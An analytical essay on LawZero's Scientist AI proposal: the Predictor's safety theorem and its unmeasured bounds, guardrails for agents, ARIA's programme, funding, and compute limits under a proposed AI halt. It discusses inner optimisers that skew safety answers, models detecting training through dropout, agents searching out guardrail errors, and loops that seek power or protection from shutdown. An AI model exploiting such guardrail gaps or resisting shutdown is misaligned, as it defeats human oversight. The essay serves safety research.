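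The comparison uses log-odds, so it measures how many times larger the answer makes the odds of harm. An increase from a 1% chance to 30% multiplies the odds by about 42, while an increase from one in a billion to one in a million multiplies them by a thousand. The second increase therefore counts as more serious, unless it lies below a floor that the designers set. This suits catastrophes, where even small probabilities matter, but it relies on the Predictor being accurate about very rare events, for which there is the least data.

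The same check could apply to an action that another AI proposes. Both uses rely on the assumption that withholding is the cautious choice. That is reasonable for a request for a toxin recipe, but not for a question about how to treat someone who has stopped breathing. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where not answering is risky need a separate analysis.

Small risks can also add up. If each of 50 answers multiplied the odds of harm by 1.1 and the effects compounded, the odds would rise about 117-fold, even though each answer might pass the check. The designers therefore also limit the added risk from the whole deployment.

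### The safety theorem

LawZero would start training from a randomly initialised network, which is very unlikely to have a coherent goal. Training is meant to bring the network closer to the Bayesian posterior, which has no goal. The theorem is about the imperfect Predictors that arise between these two points.

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than the limit, compared with never answering. They sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their training score, so that those in one band are about equally far from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band at random initialisation. C_bad is the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. The theorem says that, at every step of training,

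probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof starts with the dangerous share in whichever band training has reached. That share was initially at most R_shell, and training has multiplied it by at most C_bad, so it is now at most C_bad × R_shell. Since this limit holds in every band, it also holds for the average over all of them.

Suppose at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous at any level, and training can increase that share up to a thousandfold. Then the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If training could increase the share a billionfold, the bound would be 1 and the theorem would give no assurance. These values are invented because nobody has measured either quantity, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

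They argue that R_shell should be tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users takes 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, only one Predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. They stress that this number is illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

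It matters a great deal whether the mistakes are independent, though. A neural network uses the same connections to answer many questions, so one misunderstanding, perhaps about how dependence on a chatbot develops, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If 1% of Predictors had that misunderstanding, R_shell would be at least 1% in the bands where they were found. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in an appendix, where they say the rarity can collapse if harmful errors line up with changes that barely affect the training score.

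The argument for expecting a small C_bad is that a consequence-invariant score never pushes training towards danger. Training could then find dangerous Predictors only through accidental correlations, for instance if they happened to be unusually easy to reach. This is a good reason to expect a smaller C_bad than reinforcement learning would produce, but it doesn't tell us how small C_bad would be.

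They suggest training many Predictors from different random initialisations and searching for dangerous ones with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, though the claim could still be false if the search found none. Measuring R_shell at the scores that matter also looks extremely hard, because a randomly initialised network would almost never predict as well as a trained one.

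This limits how useful the theorem would be for ending a halt. A government could check a power-grid certificate for itself, but it can't check that C_bad and R_shell are small, which is still a conjecture. If a treaty required proof before the halt could end, the 2026 theorem would not meet that requirement, although it could help experts reach a consensus.

A simpler result in the same paper doesn't require C_bad to be small. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the posterior, and its guarded deployment then becomes as safe as the posterior's would be. The result doesn't specify how much computing power is enough.

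### Assumptions and exclusions

The safety case needs more than small values for C_bad and R_shell. It also assumes that:

- Training really is consequence-invariant, and the score gives enough weight to questions about safety.
- The prior and the data are neutral, so nobody has chosen them to make honest predictions lead to harm.
- With a perfectly honest Predictor, the guardrail would keep the added risk of the whole deployment below the limit.
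- Statements mean to the Predictor what they mean to people, including statements about subjects where nearly all the data are claims.
- The causal laws that produced the data will continue to hold.

The designers must also define the harm in ordinary language. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. But they say theirs doesn't have to be perfect, partly because the Predictor can consider several interpretations of it.

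The theorem measures danger by the posterior's estimates, not by what would actually happen. If the data contain no sign that some new technology is dangerous, an honest Predictor may rate it safe, and the guardrail will then let it through. Guaranteed-safe AI has the same weakness when its world model leaves something out. Scientist AI can draw on far more knowledge than a hand-written model, but nobody can inspect all of it.

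Bengio and colleagues exclude several kinds of harm from their argument:

- People may deliberately use an honest Predictor to do harm.
- The Predictor may make uncoordinated honest mistakes because it lacks data or computing power.
- Attackers may craft questions or plant instructions to mislead it.
- Someone may build an unsafe agent on top of it, or several Predictors may interact in unsafe ways.

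LawZero would restrict access to limit misuse. Fornasiere and colleagues think a public version could be safe if users could ask only about facts, not about what agents would do, because a user could get a drug recipe by asking how an expert chemist would make the drug. The theorem doesn't cover agents built around the Predictor, which matters for the whole plan because LawZero is already working on such agents.

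LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the public announcement of the paper, acknowledges most of these limits but also concludes that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That conclusion is too strong because, although the paper gives reasons to think an honest Predictor won't scheme, a more accurate Predictor would also be more useful to someone planning an attack.

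### Experiments

The 2026 paper contains no experiments on a trained Predictor. In a LawZero experiment, Fornasiere, Mirko Bronzi and colleagues instead tested whether existing language models can detect interference with their internal activity. While a model processed one sentence, the researchers either switched off some of its activity, as in the training technique dropout, or added random noise. They then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples in the prompt to tell the two kinds of interference apart.

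Some developers use dropout only in training, so a model might in principle be able to tell from dropout that it is being trained, regardless of the text it is given. That would be another reason to doubt tests of today's models, but it wouldn't be evidence that Scientist AI works.

LawZero says it is evaluating each component at increasing scales. Nvidia donated computing resources for this in July 2026, according to LawZero (2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

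Bengio and colleagues propose several tests of their assumptions. Researchers could ask a Predictor whether a claim is true and whether people assert it, to check that it distinguishes the two. They could reword or translate a question to see whether the answer changes. They could also continue training an existing language model with contextualized data and the Scientist AI objective. This could show whether the method makes a model more honest or accurate, although the result wouldn't be a true Scientist AI because the model would already have learned from ordinary text. The experiment would need far less computing power than training a Predictor from scratch, so it could probably go ahead under a halt that limited only large training runs.

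## Whether a predictor can stay free of goals and still be useful

A Predictor that answered honestly in every test might still have a goal that the tests missed. It might also be of limited use until somebody built an agent around it, which Bengio now plans to do.

### A goal-seeker inside the network

A Predictor has to forecast what people, companies and other AI systems will do, so it needs some way of working out plans. Training might lead it to use this planning ability to choose its own answers. It would then be what researchers call an inner optimiser, a network that forecasts well most of the time but skews the answers that affect some goal of its own.

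Bengio and colleagues reply that their safety theorem covers coordinated mistakes on safety questions, whether they come from an inner optimiser or from ordinary error. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to spread a plan over many answers.

In the recorded talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) suggests a way to measure how rare it would be for a predictor to be agentic enough to outwit people. He calls a system agentic to the extent that it reaches its goals despite chance and opposition. He supposes that in Go, about one move in 100 is good enough against a reasonable opponent, and a player needs about 100 such moves to win. Random play would then win with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Picking out a winning strategy therefore takes about 664 bits of information, which Bengio would use as an agency score.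 Each extra bit halves the share of possible predictors that qualify, so hardly any randomly chosen predictor could outwit people.

The rarity of goal-seeking networks does not alone show that training will avoid them. Go programs routinely find strategies this rare because their training rewards winning. A network that predicts as well as a frontier model is also astronomically rare among random networks, yet LawZero expects training to find one. The argument therefore depends on training not favoring goal-seeking networks too. It might favor them if planning towards a goal were an efficient way to predict well. There is no strong reason to expect this, but nobody has tested it by training a full Predictor.

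Checking a predictor for goals would also be difficult. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to work on the field's problems, the field still needs a definition of "goal" precise enough to let people measure an AI system's goals or their absence. Researchers can now measure how difficult a task has to be before a system fails about half the time, but that wouldn't reveal a hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their formal version of consequence-invariance is hard to certify from a system's behaviour, so inspectors would have to examine the training data and code instead. That is fairly practical, and a real advantage over reinforcement learning, but it would show only that LawZero had followed the prescribed training method.

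### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Critics of the 2025 proposal objected that a predictor that ignored its own influence would be less accurate, because it would describe a world without itself in it. The 2026 design largely meets this objection, because the Predictor also estimates how likely an event would be after a given forecast, as in the bank-run example. The scaffold then searches for a forecast that matches the Predictor's estimate.

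Sometimes no forecast stays accurate once it is published. Suppose the chance of a traffic jam is 90% if the published forecast is below 50%, because drivers set out as usual, and 10% if the forecast is 50% or higher, because many stay at home. Only 90% or 10% could be correct, and publishing either one makes it wrong. Bengio and colleagues would have the scaffold choose the number closest to the chance that results from publishing it. Here that is about 50%, which is still wrong by 40 percentage points, so it would probably be better to publish nothing.

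Sometimes more than one forecast would come true if announced. Bengio gives the example of an AI that voters trust so much that they elect whichever candidate it names. The scaffold's rule of preferring the less harmful forecast keeps the choice out of the neural network but leaves it to the designers. In an election, they would be deciding which winner would be less harmful, and withholding the forecast seems much better. So LawZero has a good answer for the Predictor, but the whole system still influences events, and whoever writes the rule controls that influence.

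### Beliefs that the answers leave out

Suppose an AI that monitors a factory has inferred that a pressure gauge is broken. When asked about the pressure, it still answers "normal", because it learned to answer from what people write, and an engineer reading the gauge would write "normal". Its developers can't correct this by training it on accurate answers if they don't know that the gauge is broken. The problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

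Scientist AI's separation of facts from claims helps here because a user can ask about the pressure itself rather than what an engineer would say about it. The Explainer must also describe in ordinary language the hidden causes it relies on. As a result, Bengio argues in his talk, the worst a Predictor can do with enough data and computing power is answer "unknown" when it has the answer, and people can trust a confident "true" or "false". Future harm is rarely certain either way, so he would ask whether its probability lies in a given range, such as 90% to 95%, a question that has a definite answer given the data. If the Predictor wrongly answered "unknown", a guardrail that blocks everything it can't confidently rate as safe would then be somewhat less useful but no less safe.

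This is a sensible way to use an imperfect source when its confidence is justified, but that confidence may be unjustified on rare questions. Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved ELK. Some of a network's beliefs may not be expressible in words, and an inner optimiser could in principle give coherent explanations while steering the answers to safety questions. The researchers fall back on the theorem, but its bound depends on two quantities that nobody has measured, so the problem of hidden beliefs is no closer to being solved than that of hidden goals.

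Another risk is that the Predictor's statements drift away from their ordinary meaning. Bengio mentioned this when an audience member asked which part of the programme might prove hardest. "Harm", for example, might match people's usage on familiar subjects but not elsewhere. He has arguments that this shouldn't happen, and suggests tests that compare the Predictor's interpretation of a statement with that of a normal language model. These tests should work well for everyday statements but would be weakest for new technologies, where people have no settled usage to compare with.

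### Learning about causes without acting

Another objection is that nobody can do good science just by reading. Suppose people who take a certain vitamin are healthier than people who don't. The vitamin may work, healthy people may be more likely to buy it, or wealth may explain both. More records of the same kind won't distinguish between these explanations, but an experiment could. Critics conclude that a system will understand the world less well if it never acts.

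The Predictor can still learn from other people's experiments. If researchers once assigned the vitamin by tossing coins, anyone who reads their results can tell whether it works. Bengio told Wiblin in an 80,000 Hours interview that the Predictor could also learn from records of what any agent did and what followed. This answers the claim that a passive system can't learn causes at all. But existing results and records don't replace experiments that nobody has run. Bengio and colleagues assume, but don't show, that a growing dataset will reveal enough about the causes at work.

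They also allow the system to use tools, such as a database search, if this improves the answer to the current question and nothing trains the Predictor to influence the world through its searches. Running a new experiment goes beyond this kind of tool use, because somebody has to decide which experiment is worth doing.

### Three cases

Suppose a user asks for the chance of rain tomorrow and the Predictor gives 70%. It has no goal involving the weather, and the user decides whether to take an umbrella. The system chooses only whether to release the number, and it does so to avoid harm, a goal its designers supplied. Bengio is right that installing a guardrail already means "entering the agentic world", but the agency in this case is limited to releasing or withholding the number.

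Suppose a laboratory asks which of two experiments to run next. It considers two theories, A and B, equally likely. In the first experiment, a positive result has a 90% chance if A is true and a 10% chance if B is true. In the second, the chances are 60% and 40%. The scaffold can calculate each experiment's information gain, which is how much the result would reduce uncertainty about the theories. The gain is about 0.53 bits for the first experiment and 0.03 bits for the second, so the scaffold recommends the first.

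The Predictor supplied only probabilities. The preference for informative experiments came from whoever wrote the ranking rule, and the laboratory chose the theories. If people decide whether to follow the recommendation, the system is not much more of an agent than the rain forecaster. But the ranking measures only how informative an experiment is, and the most informative one might be to give patients an untested drug. Bengio would therefore add a safety goal and have the guardrail check each proposal.

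LawZero's safety case assumes that nobody has chosen the Predictor's data to make honest predictions lead to harm. If a scaffold chooses the experiments and the laboratory adds the results to the next Predictor's data, the scaffold has chosen some of that data, so the assumption depends on the scaffold too.

In the last case, a charity wants to reach a fundraising target. Software proposes three emails and asks the Predictor how likely each is to achieve the goal. The answers are 20%, 35% and 60%, and the 60% email is misleading. The software sends it, observes the response and starts again. All the Predictor's answers may have been honest, and if asked whether the email would deceive people, it would have answered yes. The software still pursues a goal, because a few lines of code pick the highest number and act on it. If the guardrail had put the risk of harm from the misleading email at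 30%, against a limit of 5%, the software would have had to choose another.

*Math for AI safety* describes a mathematical view of agency in which a goal can be written as a probability distribution over outcomes. Choosing an action then becomes much the same kind of calculation as updating a belief. On this view, someone with a good predictor already has most of an agent and needs only to add the goal.

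The charity supplied the goal here, but a goal needn't come from a person. *Math for AI safety* notes that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after another AI agent gave it to them. The loop can also produce intermediate goals. If more money, more computing power or protection from being switched off would make success more likely, an honest Predictor will report that, and the loop will favour actions that obtain them. The familiar worry about power-seeking agents therefore arises even without a hidden goal in the network. People can at least read the loop's questions and answers, which they can't do with goals encoded in a network's connections.

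Someone can read the scaffold's code and still not know what it will do. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes present-day agents as a fixed language model and a computing device joined by software, which is the same arrangement as the charity's loop. The paper calls an agent unsafe if the agent ever requests a forbidden program. It considers an agent that runs one program and, if that program stops, runs a second, forbidden one. This agent is safe only if the first program never stops, and no method can decide that for every program. No checker can therefore work for all agents, but it may still be possible to build agents that people can check, for example by limiting the number of steps and the available actions.

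### Bengio's plan for an agent

Before 2026, Bengio mostly presented the Predictor as an alternative to agents, though he had also described it as a building block for safe ones. Wiblin says that, until recently, the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI was that the world wants agents. In the April 2026 interview, Bengio said he could have explained the plan better and that an "agentic Scientist AI" is the next step after the guardrail. Like the charity's loop, it would estimate how likely an action is to achieve the user's goal, but it would also estimate how likely the action is to meet a safety goal. He believes much the same mathematics can give this agent the same kind of guarantee as the Predictor.

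The theorem in the July paper doesn't cover such an agent, and Bengio and colleagues list safety cases for agents built on the Predictor as future work. The extension may not be easy, for at least two reasons.

An agent that searches for high-scoring actions can find the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful but wrongly rated safe. An agent that picked an action at random would have a 0.01% chance of choosing such an action. If these actions also look like the most effective ones, an agent that compares 10,000 random candidates and takes the best has about a 63% chance. The Predictor is equally honest in both cases. Its theorem rules out harm from uncoordinated honest mistakes, but an agent that searches can pick out many such mistakes and act on them one after another.

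Bengio acknowledges this problem, saying that no imperfect guardrail can withstand an agent trained to defeat it. He proposes training the agent and guardrail together, as one network that answers different kinds of question, and keeping the agent from optimising where the guardrail's predictions are uncertain. This should help if the network can identify where it is likely to be wrong. Bengio says that the formal guarantee doesn't depend on that ability, but he has yet to publish the argument as it applies to the agent. With one network, a single misunderstanding could also affect both the plan and the safety check. *AI Safety* (2026) places the Scientist AI design within a wider safety architecture and would supplement the Predictor with other, partly independent controls. Adding these controls seems wise, and more important for the agent than for the Predictor.

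The other difficulty is deciding what counts as a warning sign. Bengio and colleagues see a mark of intention when a system reliably brings about something that would almost never happen by chance. In a Predictor, that would mean something had gone wrong, but an agent is supposed to do it routinely for its user. A guarantee for the agent therefore has to distinguish harmful difficult goals from harmless ones, and the guardrail would have to make most of those distinctions.

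### What a halt would produce

If the halt's product is a Predictor that people consult, it could be called non-agentic, and the July theorem would apply to it as far as its assumptions hold. But the ban on powerful agents would have to continue after the Predictor was finished, because anyone with enough access could turn it into an agent by writing a loop like the charity's. Even an honest answer to "how could we cure cancer?" might be a plan that includes building a powerful agent. The guardrail might block that answer, but people who already wanted to build the agent wouldn't need the answer.

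LawZero expects Scientist AI to provide guardrails and oversight for agentic systems. This use requires agents to oversee. They could be weak ones that stayed legal during the halt, or powerful ones of the kind the halt was meant to stop, now with a better monitor. Bengio says that the guardrail "isn't the full answer" and would mainly allow more time to develop the agentic version.

If the product is that agent, the halt would produce agentic AI. People would have chosen the agent's goals and could read them, and the network it was built around would have no goals of its own. This could still be a large improvement on today's agents, which may pick up goals that nobody chose. But advocates would have to defend it as a safe agent, and they couldn't cite the July theorem to support it.

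If a treaty's exit condition required only that the trained network have no goals, it would permit the charity's loop, because the goal is in the scaffold. The condition would have to apply to whole systems, including who may give them goals, which actions they can take without approval and how many steps they can run. Governments that ended a halt because they accepted the July theorem would also need to keep restricting agents built on the Predictor until somebody had made a separate safety case for them.

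## How much time the two agendas need and whether a halt would supply it

Published estimates of the time needed range from about a year to several decades, and occasionally centuries. The short estimates are mostly for a demonstration or a first product, and the long ones mostly for safe superintelligence. None of them covers how long it would take to build a frontier-scale system of either design with its guarantee intact, and premise 3 depends on that figure.

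### What the published figures measure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants an indefinite worldwide moratorium, gave one of the longer estimates in TIME in March 2023. He thought that making superhuman intelligence safe, meaning only that it wouldn't kill everyone, could reasonably take at least half of the more than 60 years since people first proposed and studied AI. The 30-year figure deserves little weight because it rests on an analogy with the age of the field. His better argument for slow progress is that engineers normally learn from failures, but the first serious failure of a superhuman AI might leave nobody to learn from it. They would therefore have to get nearly all their practice on weaker systems.

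Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote later that year that even decades might or might not be enough. Developers would need alignment breakthroughs, whose timing nobody could predict, and security good enough to stop others from stealing their models, which he thought could take years. Matthew Barnett's figure of decades or centuries covers only a strict proof that a new AI system is safe even if it tries to hide its intentions.

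The optimistic figures are vaguer. When one of Dalrymple's co-authors announced the guaranteed-safe framework in 2024, he wrote that with enough of a push people could plausibly implement it on a "moderately short time scale", possibly without any new fundamental insight. He gave no number of years. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that LawZero needed to accelerate its work in "the coming year or two", but he was explaining when he needs engineers and computing power, not when the work would be finished.

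| Date | Who | Stated time | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Yudkowsky in TIME | 30 years or more | Superhuman AI that doesn't kill everyone |
| 2023 | Karnofsky | Even decades might not be enough | All the protection that transformative AI would need |
| 2023 | Matthew Barnett | Decades, perhaps centuries | Strict proof that a new AI system is safe |
| 2024 | A co-author of Dalrymple's | "Moderately short" | Guaranteed-safe AI, given a large research effort |
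| 2024 | *A Narrow Path* | 20 years | How long to prevent superintelligence while countries build institutions |
| 2025 | Barnett and Scher | Years, decades or centuries | How long a moratorium might last |
| April 2026 | Bengio, to 80,000 Hours | Soon, given enough staff | A small or fine-tuned guardrail |
| April 2026 | Bengio, to 80,000 Hours | The coming year or two | Period for speeding up the engineering |
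| April 2026 | Bengio, to 80,000 Hours | "More years than months" | The agentic version of Scientist AI |
| May 2026 | Ammann | Mid-2024 to end of 2027 | ARIA's funding for tools and demonstrations |
| 2026 | Larsen, co-author of *AI 2040* | "Maybe a decade or so" | Developing superintelligence under a verified deal |
| November 2026 | Be Giant, on LawZero's plans | 2027 | First working products, starting with a guardrail |

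The estimates from Dalrymple's co-author and Barnett concern different kinds of proof, so they conflict less than they seem to. Barnett was thinking of a proof about the AI itself, whereas a gatekeeper checks only the effects of the AI's outputs. The shorter estimate seems closer to the truth for a power-grid controller, but Barnett's may well be closer for an AI that advises a government, because nobody knows how to write the world model for that case.

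*A Narrow Path* aims to hold superintelligence back for 20 years. It doesn't derive that figure from a research schedule, so the figure doesn't establish that 20 years would be enough for the research.

The long estimates from 2023 were also made when AI did little research. If AI agents can now do much of the work, research that would have taken 30 years at the old pace might take considerably less time. It is hard to say how much less, but ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has already had to rewrite its schedule for this reason.

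### What happened to ARIA's programme

Dalrymple's programme has a budget of £59 million. It started in mid-2024 with three strands: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. For the machine-learning strand, ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single nonprofit that would develop the capabilities a gatekeeper needs. It first offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to write full proposals.

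ARIA cancelled the £18 million award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he had come to think ARIA would more likely than not have chosen no team. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, matched his impression. He now expected many of the capabilities the award would have funded to arrive soon "by default". The £18 million went to the tools strand.

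ARIA next moved the applications strand to cybersecurity, dropping a planned second round of funding for uses in the physical world, such as energy networks. It let first-round projects finish. The team on one of them, which studied pharmaceutical supply chains, had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built models of the chains.

ARIA's original plan allowed for the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, in which case people might have had to go through a gatekeeper to use it. ARIA now considers that hypothesis false. Anyone who can download a powerful model can run it without a gatekeeper, and a halt agreed today would not remove the copies already in circulation.

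In May 2026 Ammann, who had taken over from Dalrymple as director, also set aside the programme's political aim. The 2024 plan was to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable gatekeepers. She writes that timely international agreement on this has become "less likely" and that the programme will instead concentrate on making society more resilient.

The remaining work is useful but much more modest than a guarantee for advanced AI. ARIA is inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks the results. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now rely on. ARIA's money runs out at the end of 2027, but that date is little guide to when guaranteed-safe AI would be ready,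 because Ammann expects other people to build the most important applications after the programme ends.

The AI race helped the technical work. Companies were on course to deliver, at no cost to ARIA, much of what it had reserved £18 million for. If a halt had frozen frontier models in mid-2024, ARIA would still have needed that strand of work and would have had to run it under whatever limits the halt placed on training.

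The race probably hindered the political work, and a halt would have helped it. Governments that had agreed on a halt would already have inspectors and a shared view that powerful AI is dangerous. A rule requiring gatekeepers would be less demanding than the halt, but governments would still have to wait until somebody had built a gatekeeper good enough to require.

Dalrymple also hopes that AI companies will use ARIA's toolkit to train their next models. A model can learn to pass a set of tests without writing correct code, but getting incorrect code past a proof checker is much harder, so the toolkit's problems make good training material. Better models would then get more out of the toolkit. This plan is sensible without a halt, but a halt would make developing those better models mostly illegal. Some advocates of a halt would object even now to using the toolkit for training, because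 it speeds up the development of systems they want to stop.

### LawZero's money and schedule

LawZero started in June 2025 with US$30 million and had raised more than US$35 million by August (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*). Be Giant puts the launch figure at $40 million, presumably in Canadian dollars. In April 2026, Bengio still put LawZero's philanthropic funding at about US$35 million. He was hoping for hundreds of millions from governments, and agreed that this too would be "peanuts" compared with the budgets of the leading companies.

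The government money came in September. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports C$300 million for a larger research team, a Berlin office and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. LawZero (2026) announced "up to" C$300 million, or about US$220 million, so the sum may be smaller. Bengio expects a full-scale model trained from scratch to cost billions. If it cost US$2 billion, the whole grant would pay for about a ninth of it.

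He thinks money on this scale is enough for a proof of concept, which would persuade companies or governments to pay for the rest. He described two kinds of experiment to 80,000 Hours. In one, LawZero would train small models (fewer than about 10 billion parameters) from scratch and compare each with an existing open model of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would continue training a larger existing model with the Scientist AI objective. If the method works, measured deception should fall during this fine-tuning without a loss of ability.

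The second part is hard to show with standard benchmarks. LawZero found that most open models score worse on them after a little fine-tuning on any data. Bengio says this is probably because developers had fitted the models too closely to the benchmarks. A drop in scores would therefore not show that the Scientist AI method had reduced a model's real ability, so LawZero needs another measure before it can make the comparison its funders would want.

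The team has planned for the possibility that time runs short. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this "anytime preparedness": researchers work on quick and slow projects at once, so that they always have a best result so far to offer. The quick project is to fine-tune an existing frontier model into a guardrail, and the slow one is to train a model from scratch, which should give much stronger guarantees. If companies adopted the guardrail, it might itself gain some time, since it would lower the risk from their agents while work on the slow project continued.

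LawZero has not decided what it will sell. Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development and operations, speaks of "multiple pathways" in The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. The "first working products" in 2027 could therefore be quite different things. The most likely is a fine-tuned guardrail, which the theorem would not cover.

If the 2027 demonstration succeeds, LawZero might take two years to raise the billions it needs and train at full scale, and another two or three to build the agentic version. The finished system would then arrive in the early 2030s. These intervals are guesses, and one bad surprise, such as a Predictor that outputs "50%" for most interesting questions, could add years. On this schedule, a 20-year halt would be more than long enough, but a halt that broke down after three years would end before the agent was ready. According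 to Wiblin's summary, critics of the plan worry that without any halt Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter.

### What a halt would give the researchers

A halt would remove the deadline, and it would probably also bring in people. Bengio says that the leading companies have enough money to try a different approach but not enough attention, because they are focused on keeping up with each other through small improvements to the current one. Wiblin similarly says that a company that moved 20% of its staff to Scientist AI would fall behind its main competitor if the bet failed. During a halt, no company could fall behind in this way, and many experienced engineers would be looking for work that was still legal.

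Computing power might also become cheaper. If companies could no longer train frontier models, some of their chips would sit idle, and governments that wanted the halt to end could offer those chips to approved projects.

A halt that restricted work on better algorithms would leave LawZero with less outside research to build on. Bengio expects to reuse whatever companies and universities discover about network architecture, memory and continual learning (updating a trained model as new information comes in), because Scientist AI differs from other systems only in its training objective and the form of its data. That would save LawZero a great deal of research. Under such a halt, it would have to do more of this work itself, if the rules allowed it.

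Regulators would also have a reason to be wary of LawZero's own research. Bengio thinks Scientist AI could be more capable than present models with the same data and computing power, because it learns to look for causes. If he is right, its methods would be useful to anyone building a forbidden system. Some halt proposals would restrict algorithmic progress, and Scientist AI would look more like such progress the better it worked.

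### Whether the training runs would be legal

A common rule of thumb for the computation needed to train a language model is

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. A Predictor at the top of Bengio's small range, with 10 billion parameters, might train on 15 trillion tokens. That would take 6 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just inside the 10²⁴ limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The margin is thin. If training the Explainer alongside the Predictor tripled the computation, the same experiment would break the limit, and LawZero would have to use less text or a smaller network.

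For a frontier-scale Predictor, the cost gives a rough idea of the size. In 2023, 10²⁴ FLOP cost on the order of $1 million. At that price, $1 billion buys 10²⁷ FLOP, and prices have fallen since. The three computing limits proposed for a halt would treat these runs very differently:

| Training run | Scher and colleagues (10²⁴) | PauseAI (10²⁵) | Aguirre (10²⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Predictor, 9 × 10²³ FLOP | Legal with approval and monitoring | Legal with approval | Legal |
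| The whole C$300 million spent on one run, about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 200 times the limit | 20 times the limit | Legal |
| US$1 billion run, 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,000 times the limit | 100 times the limit | At the limit |

LawZero will spend much of the C$300 million on staff and other experiments, but even a tenth of it would pay for a run 20 times over the strictest limit. Without an exception, two of the three proposals would therefore forbid work that LawZero may already be able to afford.

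PauseAI would let a developer exceed PauseAI's limit by guaranteeing that the system is safe. LawZero could offer its theorem, but it does not yet have a number for the theorem's bound.

The fine-tuned guardrail could probably go ahead, but Bengio says his mathematics applies only to a system trained from scratch. So under the strictest limit, LawZero could finish a capable Scientist AI without the guarantee, or a small one that might satisfy the theorem's conditions, but not one that is both capable and covered by the guarantee. This is a serious defect in a halt meant to obtain such a guarantee.

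Waiting for better algorithms wouldn't solve the problem. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a Predictor that takes 10²⁷ FLOP now would fit under a 10²⁴ ceiling in a little over six years. But so would an agent as capable as today's frontier models. Yudkowsky would prevent this by lowering the ceiling as algorithms improve. If the ceiling fell as fast as the computation needed, a frontier-scale Predictor would require a thousand times the permitted amount throughout the halt.

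These limits would hinder guaranteed-safe AI much less, because its developers can use existing models and no longer plan a large training programme of their own. But they need computing power to run those models. Ammann wants "fleets of AI agents" to write and check proofs. A halt that permitted existing models but allowed only a few chips to run them would slow this work, and Yudkowsky's proposal to shut down all large clusters of AI chips would stop most of it.

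### What an exemption would have to cover

A halt meant to produce Scientist AI would therefore need an exemption for large training runs, probably for more than one, because engineers rarely go straight from a small model to one a thousand times larger. If they trained at 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and then 10²⁷ FLOP, the first three runs together would use only about 11% as much compute as the last. Each of those runs would give inspectors a chance to stop the project.

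This resembles the ideal pause Karnofsky described in 2023. Developers would take a small step whenever the risk of catastrophe was clearly negligible, then pause again, and the whole sequence might last decades. Small steps fit Scientist AI well because researchers could check at each model size whether the Predictor still distinguished what people say from what is true.

LawZero's proposed search for dangerous Predictors involves training many of them from different random starting points. Ten full-size runs of 10²⁷ FLOP each would cost about $10 billion at the 2023 price. LawZero would probably use smaller runs instead, and then someone would have to argue that the results carry over to large Predictors. Bengio says that a deployed system would currently need retraining or fine-tuning to absorb new data, so if an exemption expired after one successful run, the Predictor's knowledge would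 slowly go out of date.

The exemption would also have to keep existing models available. Wiblin suggested that LawZero could use language models to work out who said what, when and where in its training text, and Bengio replied that this was the plan. The finished Predictor wouldn't reuse those models' networks, but they would have processed its training data, so a hostile or error-prone model could mislabel claims as facts. Bengio's approach limits the damage because engineers decide which databases count as verified. He also expects a small percentage of errors to make little difference, which is plausible if the errors are random. Consistent errors about safety would be worse, and inspectors should look for them.

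Some advocates of a halt would grant none of this. Yudkowsky wants no exceptions for governments or militaries. He would consider one only for AI trained solely on biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet and not to the point where it starts talking or planning, and he would drop even that if it complicated matters. A Predictor would not qualify and so would be illegal, because LawZero wants it to learn from what people write and to forecast what planners will do. Yudkowsky also doubts that the eventual solution would consist of "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers", which fairly describes the Predictor's network, so on his view Scientist AI is also the wrong product for a halt.

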